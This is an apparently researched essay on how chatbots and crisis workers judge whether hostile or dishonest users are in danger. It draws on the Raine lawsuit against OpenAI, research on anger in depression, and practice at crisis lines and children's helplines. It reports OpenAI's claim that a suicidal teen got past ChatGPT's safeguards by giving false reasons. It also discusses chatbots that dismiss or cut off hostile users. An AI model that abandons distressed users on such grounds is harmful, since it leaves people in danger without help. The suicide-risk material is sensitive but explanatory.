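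OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer of 25 November 2025, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he told the chatbot in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. According to OpenAI's filing, he said they ignored him.

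OpenAI also argued that Adam had circumvented ChatGPT's safeguards, partly by giving false reasons for his requests. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA: OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit* quotes the filing as attributing the harm, at least partly, to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use". The company pointed out that its terms prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm.

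The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this answer "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the very way the company had programmed it to act, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen’s misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI responded to the wider criticism in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), saying that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

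In his *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court joined the case with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT and paused all 12 until a trial judge could take charge. OpenAI had supported joining the cases, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. By then, Microsoft was also a defendant in the litigation.

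*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private suits filed on 14 October. An advocacy group working on the suits expects them to join the same proceeding. Eight state attorneys general announced their own lawsuits against OpenAI that day. The two San Francisco orders dealt with how to run the litigation and did not decide whether OpenAI is liable for Adam Raine's death.

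### False reasons and real danger

The two sides disagree about what caused Adam's death and who is responsible for it, but on both accounts he was in real danger. OpenAI's own answer to the lawsuit describes a boy with years of suicidal thoughts. If the court accepted everything OpenAI has said about circumvention, it would find that Adam also misled ChatGPT about why he was asking. His would then be a case of distress expressed through a tactic.

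People in danger have ordinary reasons to lie about it. A user who says they want to die can expect a refusal and a crisis line, and perhaps a message to someone they know. A user who wants none of those has an obvious reason to give a harmless explanation instead. Shame or fear of hospital could lead to the same lie, even if the user isn't trying to get around a refusal.

A malingering patient claims to be worse than they are, while a suicidal user with a harmless cover story claims to be better. Both fit the definition of strategic manipulation, but discovering the lie affects the estimate of danger differently. Discovering that someone invented their suicidal thoughts is a reason to lower it, at least somewhat, whereas discovering that someone invented a harmless reason for a dangerous question may be a reason to raise it.

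A lie can be evidence that a user is in danger. In an invented example, 1,000 users give a harmless reason for a worrying question, and 50 of them are in danger. Of those 50, 80% are lying about the reason, compared with 20% of the other 950, who might lie out of embarrassment or to avoid a lecture. That makes 40 liars in danger and 190 who are not. If a system could identify the lies, the probability of danger for a user it caught lying would rise from 5% to about 17%. If users who were not in danger lied more often than those who were, a lie would lower that probability instead. A system that recorded only "manipulative" would lose the distinction between liars who were in danger and liars who were not. If it also treated manipulation as the opposite of distress, it would become less concerned about the liars in this example when it should become more concerned.

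A cover story also doesn't cancel earlier signs of distress. A user who described wanting to die on Monday may still be at risk on Thursday, even if the innocent reason they give for a question that day is true. If the Raines are right about the 377 flagged messages, OpenAI's systems had evidence of danger that did not depend on whether Adam was telling the truth about any one request.

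## Anger and hostility as expressions of distress

Anger is common in depression, and crisis lines train their workers to listen for it as a sign of suicide risk. But people often expect someone in distress to sound sad, so a user who insults a chatbot or makes demands, such as "stop giving me hotlines and just answer", may seem less likely to be in danger.

*Irritability in Adult Depression and Anxiety* (Uebel, 2026) describes a 34-year-old man who sees his doctor about poor sleep and a "short fuse". He denies feeling sad. His partner says he has spent weeks snapping over small things and withdrawing from people, and he is drinking more. Uebel treats his irritability as the clue that he is depressed. About half of adults in a depressive episode are irritable for much of it. But the American diagnostic manual counts irritability as a symptom of depression only in children and adolescents,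 so a doctor using the adult criteria could easily miss it.

### How distress turns into anger

Irritability is a lowered threshold for anger, and Uebel notes that poor sleep, hunger and pain all lower it. Someone who has been depressed and awake for most of a month has little patience for a stock reply, but so does a user who has merely slept badly and wants to know the safe limit of a medicine, which makes an angry reaction hard to interpret.

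Uebel also cites genetic research in which depressed adults with and without prominent irritability were almost identical, which suggests they have the same illness. In a large study of outpatients, those whose irritability fell most in the first four weeks on antidepressants were more likely to recover, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the depression itself. This link would be surprising if irritability were just part of someone's character.

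Agitation is a more urgent state, in which a person is restless. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* (Hunt, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) lists agitation and intense anger among the widely accepted warning signs of suicide, meaning signs of risk within minutes, hours or days. An agitated person may want relief immediately and hear "please call this number" as a delay. The paper also cites a review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had never said directly that they were suicidal, so indirect signs may be the only warning these people give.

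Fear of rejection can also produce hostility. Psychologists use the term "rejection sensitivity" for a tendency to expect rejection anxiously, see it readily and overreact to it. A user with this tendency may take a referral as proof that the chatbot wants to be rid of them, and reply with contempt.

*An Analysis of Suicide at a Training Center* proposes that this sequence can end in suicide. It reviews 32 suicides and describes in detail six patients who were in psychotherapy when they died. In its account, the patients' hostility and dependence provoked hostility from their therapists, who rejected them, and the suicides followed. This is a hypothesis based on a few cases whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and therapists presumably also rejected some patients who lived.

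Finally, some men may show anger because they have learned not to show sadness. Uebel points out that men are diagnosed with depression about half as often as women but account for about three-quarters of suicides, which hidden depression might help to explain. The evidence that anger means something different in men is weaker. Perlis, Uslu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 42,739 people online for *Prevalence and correlates of irritability among U.S. adults* and found that women were more irritable than men. Irritability was most strongly associated with suicidal thoughts in men, but the difference was small. Each extra point on a scale from 5 to 30 was associated with 25% higher odds of such thoughts in men and 23% higher odds in the whole sample.

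### Anger attacks in depressed patients

Some people with depression have "anger attacks", which are sudden, intense spells of anger with a racing heart, sweating, flushing and a feeling of being out of control. *Depression with anger attacks* (1998) reports that patients find these attacks uncharacteristic and inappropriate to the situation. Fava and Rosenbaum (1999), in *Anger attacks in patients with depression*, add that they typically happen when a person feels emotionally trapped.

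In *Anger attacks in depressed outpatients and their response to fluoxetine* (1991), 34 of 79 patients with major depression (43%) reported in a questionnaire that they had anger attacks. The attacks were also more common among 31 younger patients (48%) than among 29 healthy people of similar age (21%).

In *Anger attacks in unipolar depression, Part 1*, Fava, Rosenbaum and colleagues (1993) studied 127 depressed outpatients who were not taking medication. Of these, 44% reported anger attacks, and they were more anxious and hostile than the rest. The researchers gave 85 of the 127 patients the antidepressant fluoxetine for eight weeks, and the attacks stopped in 71% of the treated patients who had been having them. This is consistent with the anger being part of the depression, but the study had no placebo group, so some of the attacks might have stopped without the drug.

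A later antidepressant trial, EMBARC, linked anger attacks to suicidal thoughts. Of 293 depressed patients, 37% reported having had anger attacks in the past six months. Psychiatric News' *Suicidal Thoughts Elevated Among Depressed Patients Reporting Anger Attacks* (2020) describes an analysis by Manish Jha and colleagues that found these patients had more suicidal thoughts than the others, both at the start and during treatment. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for depression, anxiety, hopelessness, general irritability and a history of suicidality. In a second paper on the trial, *Anger attacks are associated with persistently elevated irritability in MDD*, the patients with attacks were about as depressed as those without. A system that took anger as a sign that someone wasn't depressed would therefore miss people who were about as depressed as other patients and more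 likely to be thinking of suicide.

Anger also seems to go with worse depression over the long run. *Overt irritability/anger in unipolar major depressive episodes* (2013) followed depressed patients for up to 31 years. HealthDay reported that 54.5% of the 536 patients were openly irritable or angry at the start, and that their depression was more severe and more chronic.

In some people, anger comes before suicidal thoughts. *Pre-enlistment Anger Attacks and Postenlistment Mental Disorders and Suicidality* followed new US Army soldiers, about 6% of whom had a history of anger attacks that seriously interfered with their lives. Those with this history had 1.62 times the odds of later developing suicidal thoughts, after adjustment for existing psychiatric disorders (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.42).

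In these studies, people reported on their anger over periods of weeks, months or years. The studies did not record how depressed people react when offered a crisis line, so the 37% and 44% figures can't be used to estimate the share of distressed users who would insult a chatbot.

### Patients whom doctors come to hate

Clinicians were writing about hostile patients long before anyone measured anger attacks. In 1974, the psychoanalysts John Maltsberger and Dan Buie argued in *Countertransference Hate in the Treatment of Suicidal Patients* that suicidal patients can make their therapists hate them. They argued that this hatred is a mixture of malice, the urge to hurt the patient, and aversion, the urge to get away. Countertransference, in the broad sense that most researchers now use, means a clinician's emotional responses to a patient.

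Aiken and Newsome (2022), in a podcast about the paper, describe how malice and aversion appear in ordinary practice. A therapist acting on malice might argue more than necessary, or commit a patient to hospital when the need is unclear. One acting on aversion might forget to return calls, daydream during sessions, or refer the patient to somebody with "more expertise". Therapists are more disturbed to notice malice in themselves, but Buie considered aversion more dangerous because a patient who feels abandoned may attempt suicide again.

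Maltsberger and Buie advised therapists to acknowledge their hatred, bear it and keep it in perspective, so that it would not drive their decisions. Aiken and Newsome warn that therapists who can't admit to the feeling may overcorrect, for example by trying to rescue the patient.

*Countertransference Reactions to a Suicidal Patient* (Rensko, 2017) applies the idea to an episode from Rensko's psychiatric training. A young man on the ward said he wanted to die, then stopped speaking and refused to move. Rensko arranged for staff to keep him in sight and left for a meeting. Soon afterwards, the patient tried to harm himself. Rensko later saw leaving as avoidance. That may be right, but a doctor with a meeting to attend might also have left a patient they liked, and the interpretation seems hard to check.

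A chatbot's redirection can look much like aversion to a user. A therapist tired of a patient and a chatbot following a safety policy may both say that someone else is better placed to help. The user sees only the referral, and someone who already expects rejection is unlikely to assume the kinder explanation.

In *Taking Care of the Hateful Patient* (1978), the psychiatrist James Groves described four types of patients whom most doctors dread, as opposed to those who clash with one particular doctor. He treated the doctor's reaction to each type as useful information about what the patient needed.

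| Groves's type | What the doctor tends to feel | What Groves advised |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent clingers, who want ever more attention | Aversion | Set limits early on what the relationship can offer |
| Entitled demanders, who threaten and belittle | A wish to hit back | Agree that they deserve good care, and direct the demand towards that |
| Manipulative help-rejecters, who report that nothing works | Gloom and self-doubt | Share some of their pessimism, so that they need not stay ill to keep the doctor |
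| Self-destructive deniers, who persist in what is killing them | Malice, even a wish that they would die | Give up on perfect care and keep looking after them |

Groves saw the demander's hostility as a defence against a fear of abandonment. This explains his advice, because a doctor who retaliates confirms the fear. Levinsohn and Herschkopf (2024) describe a trainee psychiatrist whose patient told her that at a more prestigious hospital he might "actually get some help". She angrily offered to arrange a transfer. After consulting her supervisor, she told the patient at their next meeting that he deserved the best possible care, and set out a plan she called the gold standard.

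The 1974 and 1978 papers rest on clinical experience and include no measurements, so they are better evidence that something happens than of how often it does. Linehan's objection to the word "manipulative" also applies to Groves's description of help-rejecters, who may be accurately reporting that the treatment has failed.

### Dislike as a clue and as a cause

If suicidal patients provoke particular feelings in clinicians, clinicians could use those feelings as evidence of risk. *Distinctive emotional responses of clinicians to suicide-attempting patients* (Yaseen, Briggs and colleagues, 2013) tested this with the Therapist Response Questionnaire, which has 79 statements such as "I liked him/her very much". Forty clinicians completed it for 82 patients, recalling the last session before each patient attempted suicide, died by suicide or died unexpectedly of another cause.

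The clinicians had liked the suicidal patients less, giving them an average liking score of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.8 for those who died of other causes. They also admitted to returning the suicidal patients' calls less promptly, a typical form of aversion. But they had been more hopeful about these patients' treatment. A formula that combined hope with distress and avoidance correctly identified 63 of the 66 suicidal patients, but it also flagged 7 of the other 16.

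This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, so a patient with a 5% risk would have a risk of about 10% after a positive result. Even that is probably optimistic, because the clinicians knew what had happened to each patient and were asked about the one they remembered best. The formula was right 88% of the time in this sample, but calling every patient suicidal would have been right 80% of the time.

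Researchers have since developed a ten-item version, the Therapist Response Questionnaire-Suicide Form, which clinicians can fill in right after meeting a patient to rate how connected, distressed and hopeful they themselves felt. The developers tested it with 346 outpatients in New York and found that scores correlated with measures of suicidal thoughts and risk, but no correlation exceeded 0.33. Differences between clinicians accounted for between 16% and 40% of the variation in answers to each item, and some clinicians evidently react more strongly to all their patients.

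Michaud, Greenway and colleagues (2021), in *Countertransference towards suicidal patients*, reviewed ten studies with about 700 professionals and 2,247 patients. In the prospective studies, clinicians' feelings were associated with patients' later suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but the reviewers considered the meaning of this unclear. One of those studies had only 59 patients, six of whom attempted suicide.

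Studies that measured clinicians' feelings and patients' risk at the same time disagreed. In one, staff had much stronger negative feelings about inpatients who showed suicidal behaviour. Another, with 783 emergency patients, found no link between suicidal thoughts and any particular feeling. In a third, trainee psychiatrists saw 248 people who had recently harmed themselves, and felt more anxious and confused but less annoyed with those at higher risk. So a clinician's unease may be a better clue to risk than irritation, which could even indicate lower risk.

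Dislike can also do harm, whether or not it is a good clue. In *Associations between clinicians' emotional responses, therapeutic alliance, and patient suicidal ideation* (2020), 61 clinicians recorded their feelings after first meeting 378 outpatients. The clinicians and patients also rated their working relationship, or therapeutic alliance. When clinicians had responded more negatively, patients tended to rate the relationship as worse. The patients' ratings, but not the clinicians', partly accounted for a link between the clinicians' feelings and the patients' suicidal thoughts a month later.

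The study fits the idea that dislike causes harm. Perhaps patients noticed the dislike, felt less supported and got worse, or at least didn't improve. But the researchers did not assign clinicians to like or dislike anyone, so the study doesn't rule out another explanation, that patients who were already more hopeless may have been harder to like and more inclined to see any relationship as poor.

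Interviews suggest how the harm might happen. In *Exploring physicians’ emotional reactions to suicidal patients*, Kiakos, Bourquin-Sachse and colleagues (2025) interviewed six doctors in Montreal about 15 encounters. The doctors tended to feel angry or afraid when they felt threatened, manipulated or unappreciated, and then did their work without really engaging. One admitted that it may not even occur to a doctor with such negative feelings that they could do something to help. Michaud and colleagues also describe a study of 53 psychotherapy patients in which suicidality improved faster when therapists avoided mistakes that came from their own negative feelings.

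Clinicians who dislike a patient have reason to look harder at the patient, because the dislike can be a clue, and to control the feeling, because it can cause poor care. Neither reason supports the common conclusion that an unpleasant patient can't be suffering much. A chatbot that became curt with users it judged hostile could do the same harm without gaining a useful clue, since studies of clinicians' feelings do not show that a model's judgement carries the same information. Crisis-line volunteers also get irritated with callers, but they can talk to a supervisor about it.

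### What crisis-line workers listen for

Hunt and colleagues asked whether crisis-line workers treat anger as a sign of suicide risk in its own right. In an online survey, 137 workers at an Australian helpline rated from 1 to 7 how much risk each of 11 signs indicated, once for male callers and once for female callers. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to rate alike.

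They found three patterns for both sexes: mood, hopelessness and anger. The anger pattern combined intense anger with an intention to seek revenge, and for male callers it also included recklessness. The mood pattern covered sleep problems, agitation and dramatic mood changes, and for female callers it also included withdrawal from other people and heavier drinking or drug use. The workers' gender made no significant difference.

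The survey measured workers' beliefs about callers, and nobody checked the ratings against what happened to any caller. The beliefs could be right, but Hunt and colleagues knew of no evidence that male and female callers have different risk profiles. They warn of confirmation bias, in which workers listen for the signs they expect and overlook callers who don't fit. Workers might then worry less about a reckless woman than about a reckless man, without good reason.

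The workers also rated signs one at a time in a questionnaire, whereas on a real call they would hear several together. Hunt and colleagues stress that a single sign means little outside a pattern. Likewise, the irritated reply about hotlines would mean much less if the user had been asking for help with a spreadsheet.

### Hostile people who are not in danger

Most hostile people are not suicidal. People swear at chatbots because the answer was wrong, because they are drunk, or because no one will mind. Even if many distressed people are angry, that does not make anger evidence of distress.

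The objection is partly right. Suppose 1,000 users receive a referral and 50 of them are in danger, and 40% of those 50 become hostile. What the hostility says about danger depends on how the other 950 react:

| Share of the other 950 who become hostile | Chance that a hostile user is in danger |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 60% | 3.4% |

Hostility is weak evidence of danger in the first row, no evidence in the second, and weak evidence against danger in the third. In all three, a system that dismissed hostile users would miss the same 20 people in danger, and a rule that ended the conversation after an insult would cut them off. So even where hostility isn't a sign of danger, a hostile user may still be in danger.

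It is not clear which row is closest to the truth. The comparison of younger depressed patients with healthy people, 48% against 21%, gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for anger attacks as a sign of depression, but the groups were so small that the true figure could be from about 1 to 5. Perlis and colleagues' much larger survey also suggests that irritability is a sign of distress. People who scored five points higher for irritability had about 2.8 times the odds of suicidal thoughts, but only 1.4 times the odds when compared with people who were equally depressed and anxious. Irritability is therefore a sign of suicidal thoughts largely because it suggests that a person may be depressed or anxious. A chatbot seldom knows that already, so irritability could still be useful.

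Severe irritability looks like stronger evidence of distress. Among respondents without at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety, only 1.8% were in the most irritable tenth of the population, so at least four-fifths of that tenth had such symptoms. But these people were describing how they had felt over two weeks, in the same questionnaire that asked about their mood, which is very different from sending one rude message.

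The comparison group is also wrong for a chatbot. Everyone in the table has just received a referral, but the healthy people in these studies had not. An unwanted referral can annoy anyone, so the ratio for a chatbot's users could well be close to 1.

A change in someone's manner might be more informative than their rudeness. Depressed patients describe their anger attacks as out of character, and the man with the short fuse worried his partner because he had not always been like that. A chatbot could notice such a change only if it remembered earlier, friendlier conversations with the user.

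## How crisis lines judge whether a contact is genuine

Crisis lines have had rude, joking and dishonest callers since the 1950s. Their written procedures mostly don't address sincerity. Workers ask how much danger the person is in and act on the answers. But many workers also privately judge whether a caller is genuine, and some use small tests to find out.

### Questions about danger

Volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service, ask four questions in order (Crisis Text Line, 2020). The first is whether the texter has thought of ending their life. If so, the volunteer asks whether the texter has a plan, has the means to carry it out, and expects to do so in the next day or two. When someone answers yes to all four, the volunteer works with them on a safety plan, which may include putting the means out of reach or finding someone for them to be with. Supervisors call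 the emergency services in fewer than 1% of conversations.

None of these questions tests whether the texter is telling the truth. The procedure works much better when texters exaggerate than when they deny being suicidal. A texter who exaggerates will reach the last question and take up a volunteer's time, but one who hides suicidal thoughts at the first question is never asked the other three.

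The American telephone network now called 988 adopted a fuller scheme in 2007, set out in *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007). It groups what a worker learns under four headings. Desire covers the wish to die and feelings that contribute to it, such as being trapped or being a burden. Capability covers anything that makes a person more able to act, including earlier attempts, access to means, drunkenness and extreme rage. Intent covers a plan, preparations, a stated intention to die or an attempt already under way. Buffers are things that hold a person back, such as company or plans for the future.

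| What the worker finds | Level of risk |
|---|---|
| Desire alone | Usually low |
| Capability, intent or both, without desire | Moderate with strong buffers, more serious without them |
| Desire with either capability or intent | Moderate with strong buffers, close to the highest level without them |
| Desire, capability and intent | High, whatever the buffers |

Suicidal desire alone counts for little because it is so common among crisis line callers. Joiner and colleagues also list engagement with the worker as a buffer against suicide, so under their scheme, if a caller argues or won't talk, that is if anything a reason for slightly more concern. The individual factors are fairly well researched, but Joiner and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested the scheme as a whole.

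The 2007 policy required workers to ask every caller about suicide, though not every caller needs the full assessment. Joiner and colleagues proposed opening with three questions about current suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts in the past two months, and any past attempts. The second and third questions give people another chance to disclose. A caller who denies thinking about suicide today may find it easier to admit having thought about it last month, and a good response to that can build enough trust for them to say more. Workers who ask all three questions therefore treat a first denial as provisional. Under VERA-MH, a test for chatbots, a chatbot is no longer expected to guide users to human care once they have denied having suicidal thoughts.

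Workers sometimes worry that asking about suicide will upset people or give them the idea. Joiner and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which such questions did not make young people, even those already at higher risk, more distressed or more suicidal.

According to 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation*, a new safety policy replaced the 2007 standards in 2022. The current version, *Suicide Safety Policy 2024*, still requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, and its accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, keeps the four headings. A counsellor following these rules would respond to "stop giving me hotlines and just answer" by asking about suicide, because that reply doesn't establish how much danger the person is in.

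The rules still leave some room for personal judgement. Mental Health Minnesota, one centre in the network, defines imminent risk in its *988 policies and procedures* as the counsellor's belief that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves if nobody acts. A counsellor who thinks a caller is making things up is less likely to form that belief.

### Sorting a queue by algorithm

A busy text line must also decide which texters to answer first, before anyone has asked them a question. When Crisis Text Line opened in 2013, it moved texters to the front of the queue if their first messages contained any of 50 words that staff had chosen mostly by instinct, such as "die" or "suicide". Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that the list flagged people who wrote that they were depressed but not suicidal, and missed people who described what they were about to do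 without using a listed word.

By 2017, Crisis Text Line had replaced the list with a program trained on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors later rated as high-risk. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, the program raised 52% fewer false alarms than the list and had a 13% lower miss rate. Crisis Text Line also reported 90.2% accuracy, which is hard to interpret because a program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate if about 1% of texters are at imminent risk.

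Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* introduced a later version, built from neural networks, that identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. This figure is more useful, though a false alarm rate would make it more useful still. The program found many words and word combinations that indicated high risk more strongly than "suicide" did.

These programs learned from counsellors' ratings and could have learned the counsellors' mistakes too, just as a system trained on annotators' labels can learn the annotators' mistakes. A mistake does less harm here because the program sets only the order of the queue. A texter it wrongly ranks low waits longer but still gets the same questions as everyone else. These versions read only the opening messages, so their results can't show whether a person's reaction to a counsellor would have improved the ranking.

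### How often workers ask

Crisis line workers often leave out questions about suicide risk. Joiner and colleagues describe a study in which researchers silently monitored 1,431 calls to 14 American crisis centres and found that workers asked less than the centres' own procedures required. In 723 of the calls, just over half, the worker did not ask about suicide. In 159 calls, workers knew that the caller was considering suicide and had decided on a means, but they asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was already under way.

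A second study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, followed up 801 callers about three weeks after crisis centres had classed them as non-suicidal. Of these, 52 (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they first rang, and 27 of the 52 said they had told the worker so. Nearly 12% of the 801 reported having such thoughts either during the call or since. Some callers may have misremembered what they said, but workers seem to have classed about half of the 52 as non-suicidal even though those callers had disclosed their suicidal thoughts.

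Practice also differs between centres. For RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, evaluators listened to 241 calls at ten centres. The proportion of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one centre to 57% at another, and workers' compliance with the guidelines on asking about suicide varied considerably. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* surveyed counsellors at a telephone service that did not require them to ask about suicide. Of those surveyed, 26% said they never asked concretely about it or did so only if the caller brought it up. Counsellors with less stigmatising views of depression asked more readily, so a worker's attitudes can affect which callers get the chance to disclose.

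Waiting for the caller to bring up suicide is also risky. Hunt and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that suicidal people can have trouble identifying and describing their emotions. If that is right, some of the people in most danger are among the least able to say so. A caller's silence about suicide is much weaker evidence of safety when nobody has asked.

Suicidal callers seem to value being asked about their safety. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) reports interviews with 437 suicidal adults who had called 12 centres in 2020 and 2021. Callers whose counsellor had assessed their safety were more likely to say the call had helped. This may be partly because counsellors can more easily assess callers who are already cooperating.

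### How Samaritans volunteers look for false callers

The fullest account of how crisis-line workers judge sincerity comes from a two-year study of Samaritans, which the charity funded. Between March 2008 and May 2009, researchers spent more than 200 hours observing the charity's work around the UK, including at nine branches, and interviewed 66 volunteers. To protect callers' confidentiality, they did not listen to the calls.

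Samaritans asks its volunteers to accept every caller without judging them, but also to log each call, which requires a judgement. In the annual figures that Samaritans published in 2012, volunteers had recorded 21% of callers as expressing suicidal feelings, 55.7% as distressed but not suicidal, and 20.8% as in some way inappropriate or abusive. The researchers came to think that the true share of inappropriate calls was considerably higher. The 20.8% figure is based on volunteers' impressions, often formed in a few minutes.

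Many of the inappropriate calls came from men seeking sexual gratification, and some of these were obvious. The harder cases were callers who told a convincing story and turned out to have told it to other volunteers before. Several volunteers found these deceptions more upsetting than the openly sexual calls, and one described feeling like somebody's puppet.

Samaritans volunteers learned to be wary of certain openings. A caller who asked which branch had answered probably knew the system, and one who asked for the volunteer's name might want a more personal conversation than the service offers. Volunteers used indirect tests and seldom accused anyone outright, because a rebuff could seriously harm a genuine caller.

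One test was to turn the conversation to feelings and end the call if the caller couldn't or wouldn't follow. The official reason was that someone who won't discuss feelings can't get much out of emotional support, but volunteers also used the test to expose false callers. Another test was to ask directly about suicide, which volunteers thought put off people with another motive and encouraged genuine callers to open up. They might also ask why the person had rung that day, or remark that the two of them seemed to have spoken before.

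The researchers didn't check whether any of these tests were accurate, and the volunteers usually never found out whether a caller who failed one had been lying. The interviews are good evidence that experienced volunteers believe in the tests, but they can't be used to estimate a likelihood ratio for any of them.

Turning the conversation to feelings may be an unreliable way to judge whether a contact is genuine. Research that Hunt and colleagues cite suggests that suicidal people can have trouble describing emotions, so some of them may fail this test. A teenager who has never talked about feelings to an adult might fail it too.

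Asking about suicide is easier to defend, because workers should ask anyway, but it is hard to know what to conclude when the caller hangs up. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 callers are false, and the question makes 80% of the false callers and 10% of the genuine ones hang up. Hanging up then has a likelihood ratio of 8, far better than the average lie-detection program's ratio of about 2.9. Yet 80 of the 240 people who hang up are genuine. If the volunteer also treats hanging up as proof that a caller was false, they will never discover those 80 errors.

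Volunteers are more likely to find out that they wrongly trusted a caller than that they wrongly dismissed one. A caller who fooled them may ring again with the same story, or a colleague may recognise the voice, but someone they wrongly dismissed is usually not heard from again. After years of seeing mostly the first kind of mistake, a volunteer could easily become more suspicious than callers deserve. Chatbot developers who review conversations for abuse could have the same problem, since they may later discover a successful deception but generally won't learn that a distressed user gave up.

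### Volunteers' doubts about their own judgement

Many of the volunteers knew their judgement was unreliable. One remembered a caller who described so many misfortunes that the story was hard to believe. She said she would be more sceptical now, but that such a story might be entirely true. Another recalled wrongly suspecting that a call would turn sexual. A third always allowed a 5% chance of being wrong, whether a call sounded false or convincing.

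The researchers observed one probable mistake. A volunteer thought she recognised a caller and said so, which she considered an effective way to end a doubtful call. She later checked the log, found no earlier record of the caller, and regretted being hasty.

A man told a volunteer that he had taken an overdose and wanted to die, and she said afterwards that she suspected he was lying. She may have been right, but the American standards treat an attempt in progress as the clearest sign of intent, and a worker who acts on danger doesn't need to decide first whether the caller is honest. Another volunteer admitted that it was hard to go through the questions about an ambulance yet again with someone who had raised false alarms many times and always hung up.

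When in doubt, volunteers normally took callers at their word during the call, and some said they saved their judgements for conversations with colleagues afterwards. A volunteer can therefore suspect a caller and still give the response a genuine caller would need, which is probably the study's most useful point for chatbot designers. The researchers did not think volunteers always kept their suspicions separate from their responses, though. They concluded that volunteers' habit of sorting callers and protecting themselves conflicted with the unconditional acceptance that Samaritans promises.

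Volunteers avoided revealing anything about themselves, partly to keep the focus on the caller and partly to protect themselves by giving abusive callers nothing to use against them. Some callers felt rebuffed and, in a complaint chatbot users will recognise, described the replies as scripted or robotic.

### Children who try out a helpline

Children's helplines get many pranks, and several helplines respond as though the prankster might one day need help. They use the term "testing contacts" for prank, silent or invented contacts that someone uses to try out a service before deciding whether to trust it.

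In a study of calls to Kids Help Line, an Australian counselling service, counsellors who suspected a test call rarely challenged the caller outright. Many test calls are obvious, but when one isn't, the counsellor has to avoid challenging a genuine child too early. Counsellors instead showed their suspicion indirectly, through questions and remarks that were also an ordinary part of answering a call and treated the child with respect. For example, a counsellor who hears giggling could ask who else is there. A prankster may realise that the counsellor is suspicious, while a child with a real problem and a friend beside them can simply answer.

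A question of this kind does little damage if the suspicion is wrong, so it is a better model for a chatbot than an accusation, though it still expresses suspicion. The study describes how counsellors manage doubt but does not measure how often they judge correctly.

Childline, the British helpline for children, explains its policy in a reply to a young person who regretted pranking it. Its counsellors view prank calls as testing the service. Some children ring for a joke because they are bored or friends push them into it, and others want to find out whether anyone will listen even if they say something rude or very strange. Many young people have told Childline that they used to prank it.

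Childline counsellors will never tell a child off for a prank. They also accept whatever the child says, so if a made-up story suggests that somebody is in danger, they may have to pass it on. A child therefore can't take back a disclosure by laughing at the end of it. This protects children who tell the truth and then lose their nerve, but it also means that counsellors will sometimes raise the alarm over a joke.

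The case for this policy depends on some pranksters coming back with a real problem. *Pranks, Obscene Chatters, and Ambiguous Content* (Nason, Moylan and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason Kids Help Line treats testers with dignity, and adds that a few may be looking for a rejection that confirms their low opinion of themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how many return. Even if few do, being courteous to the others takes only a few minutes a call.

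Some pranksters know how a counselling call normally goes and exploit that knowledge. Weatherall, Danby and colleagues analysed prank calls to children's helplines, including some that the callers had posted on YouTube. Unusually, the callers who posted recordings had revealed their own intentions, though people presumably post only the calls they find funny. The pranksters set traps to get the counsellor to say something taboo, or treated an innocent remark as odd. A manipulative chatbot user with the same knowledge could imitate a normal conversation and pass any test based on what genuine users usually say.

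### Ambiguous messages to a sexual assault chat line

Crisis workers cannot hear giggling in a text chat. Nason and colleagues studied a chat line for people affected by sexual assault, which volunteers run at a large public university in the American Midwest. They obtained 233 conversations from 2019 to 2021 and examined 38 (16%) that seemed to be pranks, obscene or otherwise suspicious.

The volunteers had flagged 35 conversations as prank or obscene, and the researchers agreed about 28 of them. In the other seven, or one in five of those flagged, the person had brought up something outside the service's remit, such as trouble keeping a friendship. The researchers then added ten suspicious conversations that the volunteers had not flagged or had not completed a form for.

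Some of the 38 were easy to judge because they contained extremely violent or sexual material that became less and less plausible, with no mention of feelings or a need for help. Others looked suspicious only as part of a series. Over several months, nine chats began with the words "I'm tied up". The first volunteers treated this as an emergency. Staff later decided that one person was probably acting out a sexual fantasy, and told volunteers not to engage. When the phrase appeared again after ten months, a volunteer who probably didn't know the history took it as a metaphor for emotional distress. How volunteers interpreted the phrase depended largely on what they knew about earlier chats.

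The conversations that were hardest to judge resembled those of real survivors. One person described an assault, said they felt embarrassed and dirty, and then compared the attacker's body with their own. The volunteer logged this as obscene. Another person described an assault and asked, in similarly blunt language, why they had stayed aroused throughout. The volunteer responded with sympathy. Arousal during an assault is a known source of shame for survivors, particularly men. Nason and colleagues often could not tell whether the ambiguous chats were genuine, even though several of them had worked on such lines.

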